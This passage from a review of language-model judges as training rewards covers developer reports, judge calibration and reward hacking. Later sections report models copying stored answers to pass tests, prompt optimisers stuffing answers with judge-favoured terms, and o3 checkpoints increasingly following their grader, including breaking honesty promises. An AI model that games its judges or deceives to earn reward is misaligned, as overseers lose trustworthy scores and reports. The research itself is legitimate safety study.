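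Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a short experiment. The judges in the best Berkeley run cost $4.46. In a run of that size, three frontier judges would return a total of 19,200 verdicts. These would cost about $190 at one cent each, or $850 to $1,900 at the prices Sun and colleagues paid for judging computer-using agents. A run of 1,000 steps, long enough for the kind of late failure seen at Meta and Yale to appear, would cost ten times as much.

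## What model developers report from their own training

Companies that train large models use judge rewards on a far larger scale than most academic studies do, and some describe the practice in technical reports. These reports are good evidence of which judges developers use and what problems they ran into, but much weaker evidence of how a judge affected the model, because a developer usually changes many things at once and rarely trains a second copy with a different judge.

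*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters further trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B. The company used additional training on text, two rounds of preference training, and two stages of reinforcement learning with more than twenty kinds of reward. The model's average score on the paper's benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, while its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Because these scores reflect all of the training, they don't show whether the judges contributed to the gain or the loss.

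### Comparison with a reference answer

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese company StepFun, describes a model with 196 billion parameters. For tasks without an answer key, its reward comes from a reasoning model that StepFun trained as a judge. The judge compares the policy's answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt and returns a score for how likely the policy's answer is to win. The training program then converts this score into a win rate with the Bradley–Terry model, whose usual form is:

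win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 2, for example, gives a reward of 0.88. The length penalty lowers the score before the conversion, so a penalty of 1 would reduce that reward to 0.73. Answers with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get no reward, however well they compare with the reference.

StepFun also checks the judge's reasoning. During the judge's training, a second model called MetaRM lowers the judge's reward if it prefers the right answer for a bad reason. Qian and colleagues' filter for panel discussions, which checked only the verdict, would have missed such cases. In a controlled comparison over 200 training steps, adding MetaRM improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. That is better evidence than most technical reports offer, but 200 steps may be too few to reveal the kind of hacking that appeared after 700 to 1,000 steps at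 Meta and Yale.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes an earlier version of the same approach. Its judge scored each answer −1 if it was worse than the reference, 0 if it was about as good, and 1 if it was better. If all of a policy's answers to a prompt beat the reference, they all score 1, and the policy has nothing more to learn from that prompt. A win rate can still separate a narrow win from a clear one, though part of the difference may be noise.

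Even with a better scale, a policy can exploit a fixed reference answer by inventing requirements that the reference, written before training, can't meet. One of the Meta and Yale policies learned to claim that the user had extra requirements and then meet them, which made the other answer look incomplete.

MiniMax tested its judge against several people's blind preferences. It also had the judge pick the best of several attempts at tasks with known answers. If at least one attempt is right on 80% of problems but the judge picks a right one on only 70%, the gap is 10 percentage points. The developers used this gap, along with the judge's accuracy on human-labelled examples, to improve the judge.

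To reduce length bias, MiniMax varied the lengths of the answers in the judge's training data, added examples designed to fool the judge, and changed its architecture, but the policy often still learned to write longer answers for a higher reward. MiniMax therefore monitored length during training and recalibrated the judge whenever answers grew longer without getting better. The company had little reason to invent this failure, so its account is fairly credible. The account doesn't show how well recalibration worked, because MiniMax did no comparison run without it.

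Both companies describe a single trained judge for open-ended answers. Cost may be one reason. StepFun samples eight answers to each of 512 prompts in every round of preference training. A panel of three outside judges would have to return 12,288 verdicts per round, or about $120 at one cent per verdict.

### Screening a judge before training

Thomson Reuters uses judges for most of its rewards and programs for others, such as those for citation formats and tool calls. For legal reasoning and drafting, a judge scores four to six criteria from 1 to 7. The reward is based on the geometric mean of these scores, so strong writing can't easily make up for one serious weakness. For example, an answer that scores 5 on all four criteria and one that scores 7, 7, 5 and 1 both have an ordinary average of 5, but the second has a geometric mean of 3.96.

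Before using a judge as a reward, Chen and colleagues check whether its scores agree with those of domain experts. They also check whether its scores for different answers to the same prompt differ by more than the random variation in its scoring. Experts can't repeat their review after every change to a prompt or model, so the second check, which is easier to repeat, serves as a first filter.

For the second check, the same judge scores each answer several times. The variance among repeated scores for one answer measures the judge's noise. The variance among single scores for different answers to one prompt contains both noise and real differences in how the judge rates them. The researchers separate the two with

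(signal-to-noise ratio)² = (variance within a group ÷ variance when re-scoring one answer) − 1

Three invented judges show how this works:

| Judge | Variance within a group | Variance when re-scoring | Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise as a share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 20% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 80% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 100% |

All three judges would produce advantages of about the same size, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. With judge C, the policy would learn from noise alone. Averaging three readings would raise judge B's ratio from 0.5 to 0.87, whether they came from one judge or from three judges with the same opinions.

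The ratio doesn't distinguish quality from bias. A judge that always gives longer answers an extra point has a strong signal, and so does a panel whose members all do this. Chen and colleagues state that the ratio does not show a judge is valid, and they use it only to reject judges that are too noisy. They found that it helped predict whether a reward would rise during training, but a reward also rises when a policy is hacking it.

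A judge can also fail to separate answers because it gives nearly all of them top marks. *CogEvol* (2026), a study of models that generate educational web pages, reports that under an earlier set of judge prompts, 91% of a baseline model's pages received the maximum score for scientific correctness. If the scores were independent, all eight pages in a group would tie on that measure 47% of the time. The researchers spread the scores out by adding descriptions of what each one means, and they compared the judge's scores with human ratings of 128 pages. But the same score is both the reward and the benchmark, so the benchmark alone can't show whether a policy has exploited the judge.

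Several judges can contribute to one of Thomson's rewards, but they do different tasks instead of voting on the same question. To score factuality, one judge checks each claim in a report against the cited documents. A second then decides whether any unsupported claims follow from those that passed. This avoids penalising sound conclusions, but it can spread a mistake. If the first judge wrongly accepts that a contract is void, the second may correctly reason that no payment is due and approve that claim too.

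Thomson Reuters also used judges to prepare preference pairs before reinforcement learning, when it could afford stronger judges than during the run. It dropped pairs whose factuality scores differed by less than 0.10, because the judge's randomness could have decided which answer scored higher. A developer could use a frontier panel at this stage without paying for it to judge every answer during reinforcement learning.

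### A judge tuned on fifteen cases

Agreement with experts is only useful if it holds beyond the cases used to tune the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Vansh Wahi describes several months of automated prompt improvement for contract review and code assessment. A language model rewrote the instructions given to other models, without reinforcement learning or any change to model weights. But the system kept the instructions that scored best, so it could exploit scoring errors much as a trained policy does.

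One judge rated code from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 code directories, its ratings exactly matched those of human engineers on 12 of them (80%). With the same prompt, it matched 28 of the 54 labels in the full set (51.9%). The full set includes the original 15, so the judge matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

Overfitting is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. With 15 cases, a result of 80% has a 95% interval from about 55% to 93% even without any tuning. The labels also come from different sources, since engineers rated only the original 15 directories and a model calibrated to their ratings labelled the other 39. Some of the apparent drop may therefore come from that model's errors.

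Four attempts to improve the judge by rewriting its instructions didn't help, and agreement on the full set fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Wahi then kept the rubric the same but had the judge explain its reasoning before giving a score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. The gain was only five directories, so it may not hold up on a larger set.

In another task, a judge compared a model's explanations with a reference. Through the prompt, the automated optimiser got the model to fill its explanations with terms the judge favoured, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model was no better at finding the defects. This is very similar to reward hacking, although only the prompt changed.

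A faulty test case helped detect cheating. It required the model to report an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation, which no honest review would do. Some models still scored 100% on the whole test because they had found and copied stored answers. Without access to those files, the score was 68.1%. Wahi now adds impossible cases deliberately. Developers could do the same with judge rewards by adding a few criteria that no truthful answer can meet and checking whether the judge starts to mark them as met.

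### Models that follow the grader's preferences

A policy can learn to exploit a judge without any concept of a judge, because training reinforces whatever scores well. It may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this second behavior, which they call reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its developer's wishes and one that seeks its grader's approval behave identically whenever the developer and grader favor the same behavior.

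The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, created disagreements by changing what a model believed:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. In other versions, OpenAI's leadership or EU law takes the place of the users.
2. A language model turned each description into about 4,600 articles, memos and other documents. These documents describe what the grader and the others prefer, but not how AI models behave, so the model being tested can't simply imitate an example.
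3. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Both copies then did the same tasks, and the researchers measured how far their behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

The documents need to describe two conflicting preferences because, in earlier tests that described only one, models assumed that others shared it. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might have recognised the test and chosen the answer it thought the researchers wanted.

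To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whose preferences each version followed.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader on style. When the conflict did not involve the grader, their choices changed comparatively little. Another test measured how often a model broke an explicit promise to be honest in order to complete a task. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

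| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards task completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the rate. The researchers use them because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to change.

Within each row, both copies started from the same version of o3 and faced the same tasks, so the difference in their documents most likely caused the difference in behaviour. The cause of differences between rows is less certain because the rows cover only one training run, during which the model changed in many ways. For example, a later version may connect the documents with its tasks more readily.

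The result may also not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a participant in a training course tried to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. This is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has the effect, but it doesn't refute the original result, because Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways.

The documents described an automated code grader, and the study did not compare single judges with panels. Still, a policy that has learned to look for what its grader rewards could do the same with a panel. It would gain less from satisfying one judge, but it could aim for whatever most of them reward. Exposure audits might miss this, because they look for features that the policy already produces before training. A reward-seeking policy could work out that the judges would reward a feature it had not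 produced before, and then produce it deliberately.

Some models already reason this way. On tests designed to detect such reasoning, the two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

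### Why varied training may not help

The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to train it on more varied tasks, including some where that goal earns a low reward. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would remove reward-seeking, since a policy that correctly predicts what each grader will reward will score well on every task.

They also expect further reinforcement learning to make reward-seeking more common, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. If training covers 100 equally common kinds of task, guessing what the grader wants could earn reward in all of them, while a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in just 1% of the training.

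This argument is qualitative so far. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test whether varied training favours reward-seeking.

If it does, developers who use panels may face a trade-off. Yue and Vance's results suggest that fresh prompts prevent much of the memorisation of wrongly accepted answers. A wider range of tasks might help in a similar way, but it could also make the policy more likely to learn what its judges have in common.
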